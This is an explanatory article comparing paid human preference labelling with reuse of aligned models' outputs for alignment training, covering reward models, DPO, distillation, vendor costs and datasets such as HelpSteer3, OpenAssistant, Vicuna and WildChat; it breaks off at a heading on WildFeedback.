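# Paying people for preference labels or reusing the outputs of aligned models

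## What an alignment dataset contains and who can supply it

An alignment dataset is a collection of examples and judgements that developers use to train a language model to behave as people want. They need one because the first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training, called a base model, is good at continuing text, but continuing a request is often not the same as answering it. Further training on an alignment dataset teaches the model to answer. Developers can pay people to produce this data, or they can reuse the outputs of other language models that have already had such training.

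### One prompt, two kinds of data

Lecture slides from Linköping University reproduce an example from OpenAI's 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow instructions. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced similar prompts, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth so everyone could see them.

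A developer can make two kinds of training data from this example. A demonstration is a prompt with one good answer, which the model learns to imitate. Here it would be the request and InstructGPT's reply. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected, so GPT-3's list of prompts would stay in the data as the rejected answer. The label is a human label if a person judged the answers and an AI label if a language model did. A language model used this way is called a judge model.

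Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. InstructGPT's reply, for example, is thin (it doesn't mention a rocket) and might well have been rejected if it had been compared with a fuller explanation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention in passing in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to collect judgements about which answer is better than to get an expert to write a good one.

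### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations. The model receives the prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the demonstrated answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make those tokens more probable. It minimises the loss −log p(answer | prompt), which is the same objective as in pretraining. According to the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the differences from pretraining are mostly practical. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask, and the learning rate is ten to a hundred times smaller.

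To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

A set of demonstrations contains no bad answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SODA* that a model trained on demonstrations learns what good answers look like but gets no information about what to avoid, especially its own characteristic mistakes. Preference pairs supply that information.

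### Training on preference pairs

The InstructGPT team used its pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To get from labels to scores it needed some assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

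P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Each answer has a strength equal to e raised to the power of its score, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 95% if A leads by three. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between the scores matters. A score has no meaning by itself, since adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

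During training, the reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores three points lower, so the model's parameters change most on the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

Ouyang and colleagues collected these judgements for about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each contractor rank between four and nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the preferences of contractors whose judgements had not been used in training. That is close to the contractors' rate of agreement with one another, and it would be unreasonable to expect much more.

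The formula is only an approximation. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways real preferences break the formula's assumptions: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those choices.

Once developers have a reward model, they can run reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reinforcement learning step needs prompts but no further human labels; Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3,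 which has 175 billion.

This is a lot of machinery. It means training several models and generating text throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the objective in the previous paragraph, high scores minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

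r(A) = β × log[p(A) / p₀(A)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where p is the probability of the answer under the trained model and p₀ its probability under the starting model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term drops out of the difference between their scores, and the difference is all that Bradley–Terry requires. A developer can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the formula in place of scores and train on the pairs directly. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

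Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as the longer procedure. It has since become the best known of a family of similar methods. Lambert recalls in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that practitioners took a while to discover that DPO works best with surprisingly low learning rates.

Both methods require one chosen answer and one rejected answer, and the mathematics is the same whether a contractor or a judge model chose between them.

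### Prompts, answers and labels from different suppliers

A preference pair consists of a prompt, the answers and a label, and a developer can buy or reuse each of them separately. InstructGPT is the standard example of training on human data, but the parts of its pairs came from different sources. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, where a recurring notice told them that the company might train on what they typed. Contractors had written prompts for the first version because few people sent instructions to plain GPT-3. OpenAI's own models generated the answers, and contractors did all the ranking.

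| | Paid people | Users of a deployed service | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write tasks to order | Type their real requests | Generates new prompts from a few examples, or rewrites old ones |
| Answers | Write demonstrations | Seldom, since they came for an answer | Writes demonstrations, or both answers of a pair |
| Label | Rank several answers or choose between two | Choose between two answers side by side, or click thumbs up or down | Compares or scores answers as a judge model |

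A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it can form a preference pair only if the developer has a second answer to the same prompt, though some training methods accept ratings of single answers. Saved conversations between users and a deployed model contain a person's prompt and a model's answer, but often no label.

Occasionally nobody needs to judge the answers. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Lambert's other example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer runs the prompt with and without the letter condition, then pairs both poems with the full prompt and marks the one that meets the condition as the chosen answer.

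### Teachers, students and distillation

A pre-aligned model has already been trained to follow instructions and human preferences, so its outputs can be used as training data. When a developer trains another model on those outputs, the source model is the teacher and the new model is the student. This is called distillation, a term that has two meanings.

The narrower meaning came first. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. The relative probabilities of wrong answers carry information about how the large network generalises. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. In a test on handwritten digits,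 the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities.

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied the idea to machine translation in two ways. In one, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for each successive word. In the other, the teacher translated the training sentences and the student trained on those translations as if they were ordinary data. The second method did better on English-to-German translation and about as well on Thai-to-English. It worked even though the student trained on only one translation per sentence, which in the English-to-German case held on average 1.3% of the probability the teacher assigned to all possible translations.

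Most people now use "distillation" to mean training on a model's finished text. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes this everyday sense as using a stronger model's outputs, such as answers or preference labels, to train a smaller one. Distillation in this sense is supervised fine-tuning or preference training on data supplied by a model.

The kind of distillation a developer can use depends on their access to the teacher. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, under the terms of its licence, and read the probability of every token. Even then, matching those probabilities often requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Commercial services are more restrictive, and a developer who relies on one that returns only text can distil only in the looser sense, by training on that text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026)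 rules out matching token probabilities when the teacher is a closed model, because only its text is available. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls learning from a proprietary teacher's text alone "black-box distillation".

### Whose answers are in the data

The choice of supplier also depends on whether the data should be on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means the model exactly as it stands at the current update. For preference data, Lambert uses it more loosely to mean answers from the current family of models, which is the sense used here. InstructGPT's pairs were on-policy because the contractors ranked answers from the models that OpenAI was training. A public dataset of pairs from a dozen unrelated models would not be on-policy.

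It matters which model wrote the answers in a preference pair, because models write differently. Training makes the rejected answer less likely, which achieves little if the student would never have written anything like it. This concern applies mainly to preference pairs. Lambert exempts demonstrations, which developers use directly on a base model and which don't contrast two answers, though a teacher's prose can still suit a student poorly.

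Text from a teacher can be combined with on-policy answers. Chen and colleagues build pairs in which the teacher's answer is always the chosen one and the student's own answer, sampled once before training, is always the rejected one, so no one has to label anything. This assumes that the teacher's answer is nearly always better, which is reasonable for their students of 3 to 14 billion parameters with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, but much less so for a student close to its teacher's level. They call the method semi on-policy because the student's answers date from before training. Ye and colleagues instead keep sampling from the student as it changes. They train a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and use its output as the reward. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the term "on-policy" only to methods like this one, in which the student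 gets feedback derived from the teacher on its current answers.

### Three positions

Developers disagree about where to get alignment data. Some would pay people for preference labels, because the aim is to match human preferences and people are the most direct source of them. Others would reuse the outputs of pre-aligned models. These models already reflect a great deal of human judgement and, on Lambert's 2026 figures, can label an answer for less than a hundredth of what a person costs. Still others would have a judge model do most of the labelling and send the difficult cases to people.

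Paid human labels and the outputs of aligned models differ in what a fixed budget buys, though a cheap label is a good deal only if the model trained on it turns out about as well. They also differ in what a student model picks up from its teacher besides good answers. Reusing outputs may also require permission, because a company that sells access to a model may forbid its customers to train another model on the outputs.

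## Why human labels are expensive, and the case for paying for them

A person can compare two answers in a few minutes, but a developer who needs tens of thousands of comparisons has to organise hundreds or thousands of people. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. A smaller contract with a data vendor, spread over about six weeks, costs around $500,000.

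### How a purchase works

Most buyers go to a vendor, a company such as Scale AI or Surge AI that recruits annotators and manages their work. According to Lambert, finding a vendor depends a lot on contacts. Vendors can't organise enough qualified people to meet demand, so they prioritise customers with large budgets or famous names, and newcomers may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win customers. Lambert also describes vendors that delivered the promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and others that advertised customers they had never worked with. The default contract often forbids buyers from publishing the data, which helps explain why so little of it is public.

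Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the annotators. These get long, because "better" can mean many things. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), show what the work involves. Annotators first flag prompts they should not rate, such as those containing personal information, asking for medical or legal advice, or requiring knowledge of events after July 2024. They rate each answer on five scales, including correctness, clarity and wordiness, and write 50 to 250 words to justify their overall rating of it. After that, they say which answer is better and by how much, from "slightly" to "much", with no option for a tie.

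Buyers also have to book mathematicians and programmers through vendors weeks ahead. Lambert compares the vendors' planning to how AI laboratories schedule large jobs on their computing clusters. A team whose model isn't ready in time can't simply push the work back a month.

Data arrives in weekly batches. The buyer reviews the first few to narrow down what it wants and adjust the method, and expects to throw away a larger share of these than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Meta collected data for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, in 14 stages.

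Preference data can go stale because preference pairs work best when they are on-policy, meaning that they compare answers from the model being trained. Suppose a team trains a new version in week three while annotators are still comparing answers from the old one. Some of the labels that arrive in week four will concern mistakes the new version no longer makes. The buyer therefore needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, so that it can use each delivery immediately and send the vendor answers from the latest model. Lambert warns that data which doesn't fit straight into the pipeline often goes stale. A team buying for the first time may reach the last weeks with no improvement to show, and still have to collect comparisons of answers from a model it has little faith in. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a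 final model. Demonstrations don't go stale in this way, so buying them is less urgent.

### What annotators earn and what the buyer pays

Pay for this work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, its median for legal, medical and financial work open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller platform. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

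Mercor, a vendor that supplies professionals to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, has attracted the most coverage. In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor postings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. The company claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that by August Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

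The customer pays more than this because the vendor keeps a share. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's figures from a Mercor financial document. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. A customer therefore spends about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor receives. If that ratio holds across projects, an expert paid $86 an hour costs the customer about $129.

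Much of this money buys work other than preference labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about Mercor's contractors, follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found the company through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. These lists, known as rubrics, have become popular because nobody can test a financial analysis or an advertisement automatically, the way they can test whether a program runs. A judge model can apply an expert's rubric to any number of new answers.

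Katya's story also shows that workers bear some of the burden when buyers change their plans. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer from Mercor, to grade conversations between a chatbot and its users, came with 45 minutes' notice of an induction meeting on a Sunday evening.

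### The cost of one usable pair

Hourly pay is only one part of what a preference pair costs. A simple formula brings the parts together:

cost per usable pair = (annotators per pair × hourly cost × hours per judgement) ÷ share of pairs kept + fixed costs ÷ number of usable pairs

Suppose an annotator costs the buyer $20 an hour and takes 4 minutes to judge a pair, three annotators judge each pair, and the buyer keeps 80% of the pairs. Labour then costs 3 × $20 × 4/60 = $4 for each pair judged, or $5 for each pair kept. If the buyer also spends $100,000 on writing instructions, building software and checking the work, and ends up with 50,000 usable pairs, that adds $2 per usable pair. The total is $7 a pair, or $350,000 for the dataset. The labour for a single label costs $1.33 in this example, close to the bottom of Lambert's range.

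The cost per usable pair depends heavily on the assumptions. If the buyer keeps only half of the pairs, labour costs $8 per usable pair instead of $5. If the project produces 5,000 usable pairs instead of 50,000, fixed costs come to $20 per usable pair, so a small project pays far more per pair than a large one. If experts cost $129 an hour and need 20 minutes for each judgement, labour alone costs about $161 per usable pair.

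Four minutes may also be an underestimate. The average item in HelpSteer3 has 2,638 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. In English that is around a thousand words, which takes about four minutes to read, before the annotator looks anything up or writes a justification.

Buyers can save money by choosing more carefully which answers people compare. Some developers sample many answers to each prompt, have all of them judged, and pair the best with the worst. These pairs are informative, but every extra answer adds labour. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) generate up to 128 answers per prompt and use software to pick two for labelling. The two are chosen to resemble the rest of the sample, because typical answers tend to be good, but also to differ from each other.

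Jinnai and Honda trained a model with 7 billion parameters on pairs chosen in this way. Its answers beat the starting model's about 60% of the time, compared with 57 to 58% with random pairs and the same number of labels. Judging all 128 answers to every prompt raised the figure to 67% but took 64 times as many labels. Jinnai and Honda used a reward model in place of human annotators, partly because people would have cost too much, so the saving with real annotators could be larger or smaller.

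### A volunteer dataset and a paid one

OpenAssistant collected human data through a website from more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released the resulting 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. Volunteers wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant, rated messages for things like quality and politeness, and ranked alternative replies. They earned points and places on leaderboards instead of money. A reply earned more points if other volunteers later ranked it highly, and moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the people whose contributions drew the most complaints.

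The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. At the illustrative price above of $1.33 a task, their work would have cost about $830,000. The actual cost would probably have been a good deal higher, because writing an answer often required research. The project still needed moderators, and several companies donated computing power.

Organisers who don't pay contributors have less control over the data they get. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers ran a lottery to choose which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got past the first message. Of 270 survey respondents, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. A few enthusiasts contributed a large share of the data, so their tastes count for more.

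Another weakness of the rankings was that volunteers ranked answers written by other volunteers, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked the model's own answers. When Kilcher and colleagues used the volunteers' rankings for reinforcement learning, their models didn't improve as consistently as InstructGPT had. They suspect that the source of the answers is part of the reason, though they hadn't tested this.

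HelpSteer3's preference labels come from paid annotators. Its preference data has 40,476 items: 46% are general requests, 22% concern code, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% concern science and mathematics. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English and coding tasks, and Translated, a language-services company, supplied the rest. Annotators of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience as software engineers.

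Three to five people judged each item independently. NVIDIA dropped any item that at least one of them had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining item, it selected the three judgements that agreed best. It discarded the item if those three were far apart and otherwise averaged them.

Wang and colleagues don't report what their labels cost. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local cost of living, and Translated guarantees at least the local minimum wage. The three judgements kept for each item come to about 121,000 labels, which would have cost about $121,000 at Lambert's lower price of $1 each. That estimate excludes the discarded items and any premium for specialists, so the true cost was probably well above it.

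### Why buyers still pay

A language model can label a pair for less than a cent, so the case for paying people depends on what their labels contain. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. People make mistakes because they're tired or rushed, or because they misread the question, and these mistakes favour different kinds of answers. A judge model is more consistent, but if it is biased towards long answers, that bias will recur across its labels.

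Scattered mistakes are much easier to deal with than repeated ones. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three annotators will then be right 84% of the time, and the majority of five 90%. Training on many pairs has a similar effect even with one label each, because the errors partly cancel out. Asking the same judge model five times helps much less, since most of its errors will be the same each time.

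Buyers can also tailor the data to what a product needs. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA told its code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. The resulting labels reflected those preferences, but training on them did not produce a reliable detector of bugs. A reward model trained only on the coding items got 94% of test questions right when the better answer was also the more elaborately presented one. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, it got only 54.8% of the coding questions right, little better than chance.

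A developer can, however, put the same instructions into a judge model's prompt, so human labels give more control over the data only if people follow the instructions better than the model does or notice things the instructions leave out. Lambert mentions finer control of real products as a possible reason human data is still used, but says nobody has studied it.

Another reason, from Jinnai and Honda, is that human preferences differ between groups and a single model is unlikely to represent them all. They cite research in which ChatGPT's answers matched American culture well but adapted less well to other cultures. Annotators from many countries can at least bring different views to the data, if the buyer recruits them. In HelpSteer3, Americans made up 57% of the annotators for general requests but only 25% for code, where India and Egypt together supplied another 35%.

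Finally, according to Lambert, the laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest models, and take this as a sign that the specialists' data is valuable. Mercor's revenue partly supports this. These companies could label pairs with their own models for next to nothing, and they wouldn't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on people if they thought the models' labels would be as good. But Katya's first job was writing questions, answers and rubrics, and spending on that work is weak evidence about the value of simple comparisons. The laboratories also keep their data secret, so outsiders can't check whether the advantage is as large as the buyers believe.

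The public evidence for human labels is encouraging but limited. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a subtly wrong one. The best model trained on the human-labelled HelpSteer3 data scored 82.4%. Two datasets that mix human and AI labels gave 76.3% and 73.6%, while HelpSteer2, an earlier human-labelled dataset with 9,125 items, gave 77.3%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and the experiment did not hold the budget constant, so it doesn't show which labels are better value.

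### When the errors don't average out

The argument from scattered errors assumes that there is a right answer and that annotators miss it independently. Both assumptions can fail.

InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with one another. Agreement among HelpSteer3's annotators was much higher, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. NVIDIA calculated this score after removing the outlying judgements and the most disputed items, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason it is so high.

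Filtering of this kind is sensible if the annotator who disagreed was careless, but sometimes that annotator has different tastes. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, a majority vote among enough annotators will nearly always favour the short answer, and the data will no longer reflect the 40%. The RLHF Book's lecture on preference data lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question. OpenAssistant used a method from election theory to merge conflicting rankings, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one of a few basic fairness conditions.

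Buyers of human labels can avoid the problem with averaging by keeping every judgement and recording who made it. They can then see whether disagreements follow language, profession or country, which a single verdict from a judge model can't show. This makes the data more expensive, because three judgements are too few to distinguish a divided public from a careless annotator.

A whole workforce can also share the same errors. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts on HelpSteer3's pairs, while Translated's more often said one answer was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts Translated's annotators judged, which came from an older collection, were easier and led to answers closer in quality. Scale AI's annotators still gave firm verdicts on the coding prompts, which came from the same collection,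 so the first explanation is more likely.

Tastes that people share are a bigger worry. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers sounded, and annotators perceived fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. If nearly everyone tends to trust a confident tone, adding more annotators will only confirm the mistake. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

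Length has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on HelpSteer3's English and coding items and another on its multilingual items. When the correct and wrong answers were both short, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the first model's accuracy fell to 60% and the second's only to 78%. The two sets of labels came from different vendors and covered different prompts, so it's hard to say what caused the difference, but it suggests that the size of the bias depends on how a buyer collects the data. The first reward model, despite its stronger bias toward longer answers, produced the better chatbot on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, with a score of 9.24 against 8.81. However, GPT-4 Turbo graded those conversations, and it may also favor longer answers.

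The main reply to this objection is that switching to AI labels wouldn't remove biases towards length, style and the position of an answer, which Jinnai and Honda list among the known faults of judge models. Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits relatively easy to detect and correct in training. Flattery is harder to correct, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and a buyer may not think to mention this in the instructions. It may help to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, so that nobody grades a reply to their own opinion, but Lambert treats this as an open question. The obvious remedy for confident errors is to let annotators check the facts. NVIDIA encouraged its annotators to use a search engine, which takes time and therefore costs money.

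Someone who pays for human labels may get a language model's judgements instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers used a language model. The share could be lower for preference labels, because choosing between two answers is less tedious than writing a summary, but workers whose income depends on finishing quickly have the same incentive to automate. OpenAssistant's organisers also thought that some volunteers might have automated their entries, even though they weren't paid.

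Annotators who consult a chatbot would undermine the main argument for human labels. The buyer pays a dollar or more for a judgement that a model could have supplied for less than a cent, and the label contains the model's consistent biases instead of a person's scattered mistakes. The usual check on quality, agreement between annotators, might not catch this, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, which raises the score.

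Buyers and vendors have responded with rules and surveillance. NVIDIA's guidelines prohibit copying anything from a chatbot, and both of its vendors took measures to stop annotators from using one. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it happened anyway. Mercor had Katya install monitoring software on her computer before she could start. A buyer could also slip in some pairs that popular chatbots, but not careful people, are known to judge wrongly, and look for annotators who make the chatbots' mistakes. Each of these checks adds to the fixed costs or lowers the share of pairs kept, so a buyer who wants to be sure of getting human judgement has to pay more.

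## The case for reusing saved conversations

Saved conversations with a deployed chatbot contain prompts from people who wanted answers and responses from a model that has already had alignment training. Someone has already paid to produce both, so a developer who reuses them does not have to buy new ones. The prompts are also varied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 500 requests from each of three datasets differed in meaning. Real requests to ChatGPT scored 0.865, slightly above one dataset labelled by annotators (0.848) and clearly above another (0.751).

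### Vicuna

The best-known early case is Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers released in March 2023. The Vicuna Team (2023) trained LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The researchers first converted the web pages back to formatted text, removed some inappropriate or poor conversations, and split long ones to fit the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning, counting only the chatbot's turns towards the loss.

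Training Vicuna took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300 for the version with 13 billion parameters and $140 for the one with 7 billion. At the going rate for human labels, $300 buys at most 300 comparisons. Alpaca, a similar project at Stanford, had spent $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, an expense the Vicuna Team avoided.

To evaluate Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, chose 80 of them, and had GPT-4 score Vicuna's answers beside those of four other systems. Vicuna got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% of ChatGPT's total. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the scores did vary with the comparison. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 638 points when it scored them beside ChatGPT's, but 704 beside Alpaca's. GPT-4 was also poor at judging code and mathematics, and 80 chat questions can't show whether a student model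 has learned more than its teacher's style.

ChatGPT's answers were worth copying in 2023 because LLaMA couldn't write anything like them on its own. Saved answers lose this advantage as models improve. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that already follows instructions, on old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a reference. The choice of conversations may explain part of the drop, since users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of them. Even so, a developer today would probably keep the prompts from such a collection and replace the answers.

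### Two public collections

People who posted on ShareGPT chose to share a conversation, which is not quite the same as agreeing to have a model trained on it. Contributors to two larger collections gave firmer consent.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August that year. They come from the Vicuna demo and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 45,000 of the conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, close to the 6.17 of a Vicuna model of the same size that trained on eleven times as many tokens. A second model, trained on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for, scored 5.86. Choosing answers that users liked did not quite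 make up for the open models being weaker, though the gap is small and the collection may contain some of MT-Bench's questions.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the other collection, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who explicitly agreed to let them collect the transcripts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives the total as 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in that period, much of it apparently not conversation, and therefore uses only the data from before September 2024.

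Neither group of users resembles the public. Most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions, with many adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. WildChat's free service also attracted enthusiasts. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for mapping these collections, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Jin and colleagues removed the Midjourney requests before training. A developer who doesn't look for such clusters will train a model that is skewed toward those requests.

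### Where a preference label could come from

Both collections supply demonstrations but no preference labels. LMSYS-Chat-1M leaves out the votes. A developer who wants preference pairs has to work out which answers people liked.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and tells it to answer yes or no. The chatbot replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Training a model to imitate this exchange would do harm, but the developer can use the disobedient reply as the rejected answer in a preference pair and then needs only a chosen answer to complete it.

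The simplest source of a chosen reply is a stronger model. The developer sends it the original question, ignores everything the user said afterwards, and marks the new reply as chosen. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini answer a random set of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts again. In 88% of cases, a reward model preferred the new reply to the saved one, which most often came from a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. If the reward model was right, about one pair in eight would be labelled backwards. The label also reflects which model is stronger, not what this user wanted.

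Alternatively, the developer can use the chatbot's own second attempt, the one it made after the complaint. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind this:

E[R(reply after) − R(reply before) | the user's message contains feedback] > 0

Here R is the user's satisfaction with a reply, which nobody can observe, and E is the average over many conversations. The assumption is modest because it can hold on average even when individual cases fail. A case can fail because the model misunderstood the complaint, the message moved the task forward instead of correcting anything, or the user's goal changed. Such failures are common. When Liu and colleagues gave a reward model both the request and the complaint, it scored the second attempt higher in only 58% of LMSYS-Chat-1M cases and 74% of WildChat cases.

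Edits avoid some of this guesswork. If the user deletes everything after "YES", the edited text is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one, with no second model involved. But people often edit after copying the text into another program, where the chatbot's operator can't see the changes.

A thumbs-down on "YES, water is wet" gives a developer a rejected answer but no preferred one to pair with it. With enough thumbs or similar reactions, though, the developer can train a reward model to predict the reactions, without needing pairs.

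A vote between two replies gives a complete pair with a human label. For example, an Arena visitor who saw "YES" beside "YES, water is wet" could choose between them with one click. Votes are much less informative when the prompt is too easy or too vague to reveal a difference between the models. The LMSYS researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rate how demanding users' prompts were, then examined votes between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 won 52% of the votes on 50 prompts with high ratings and 22% on 50 with low ratings.

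### WildFeedback

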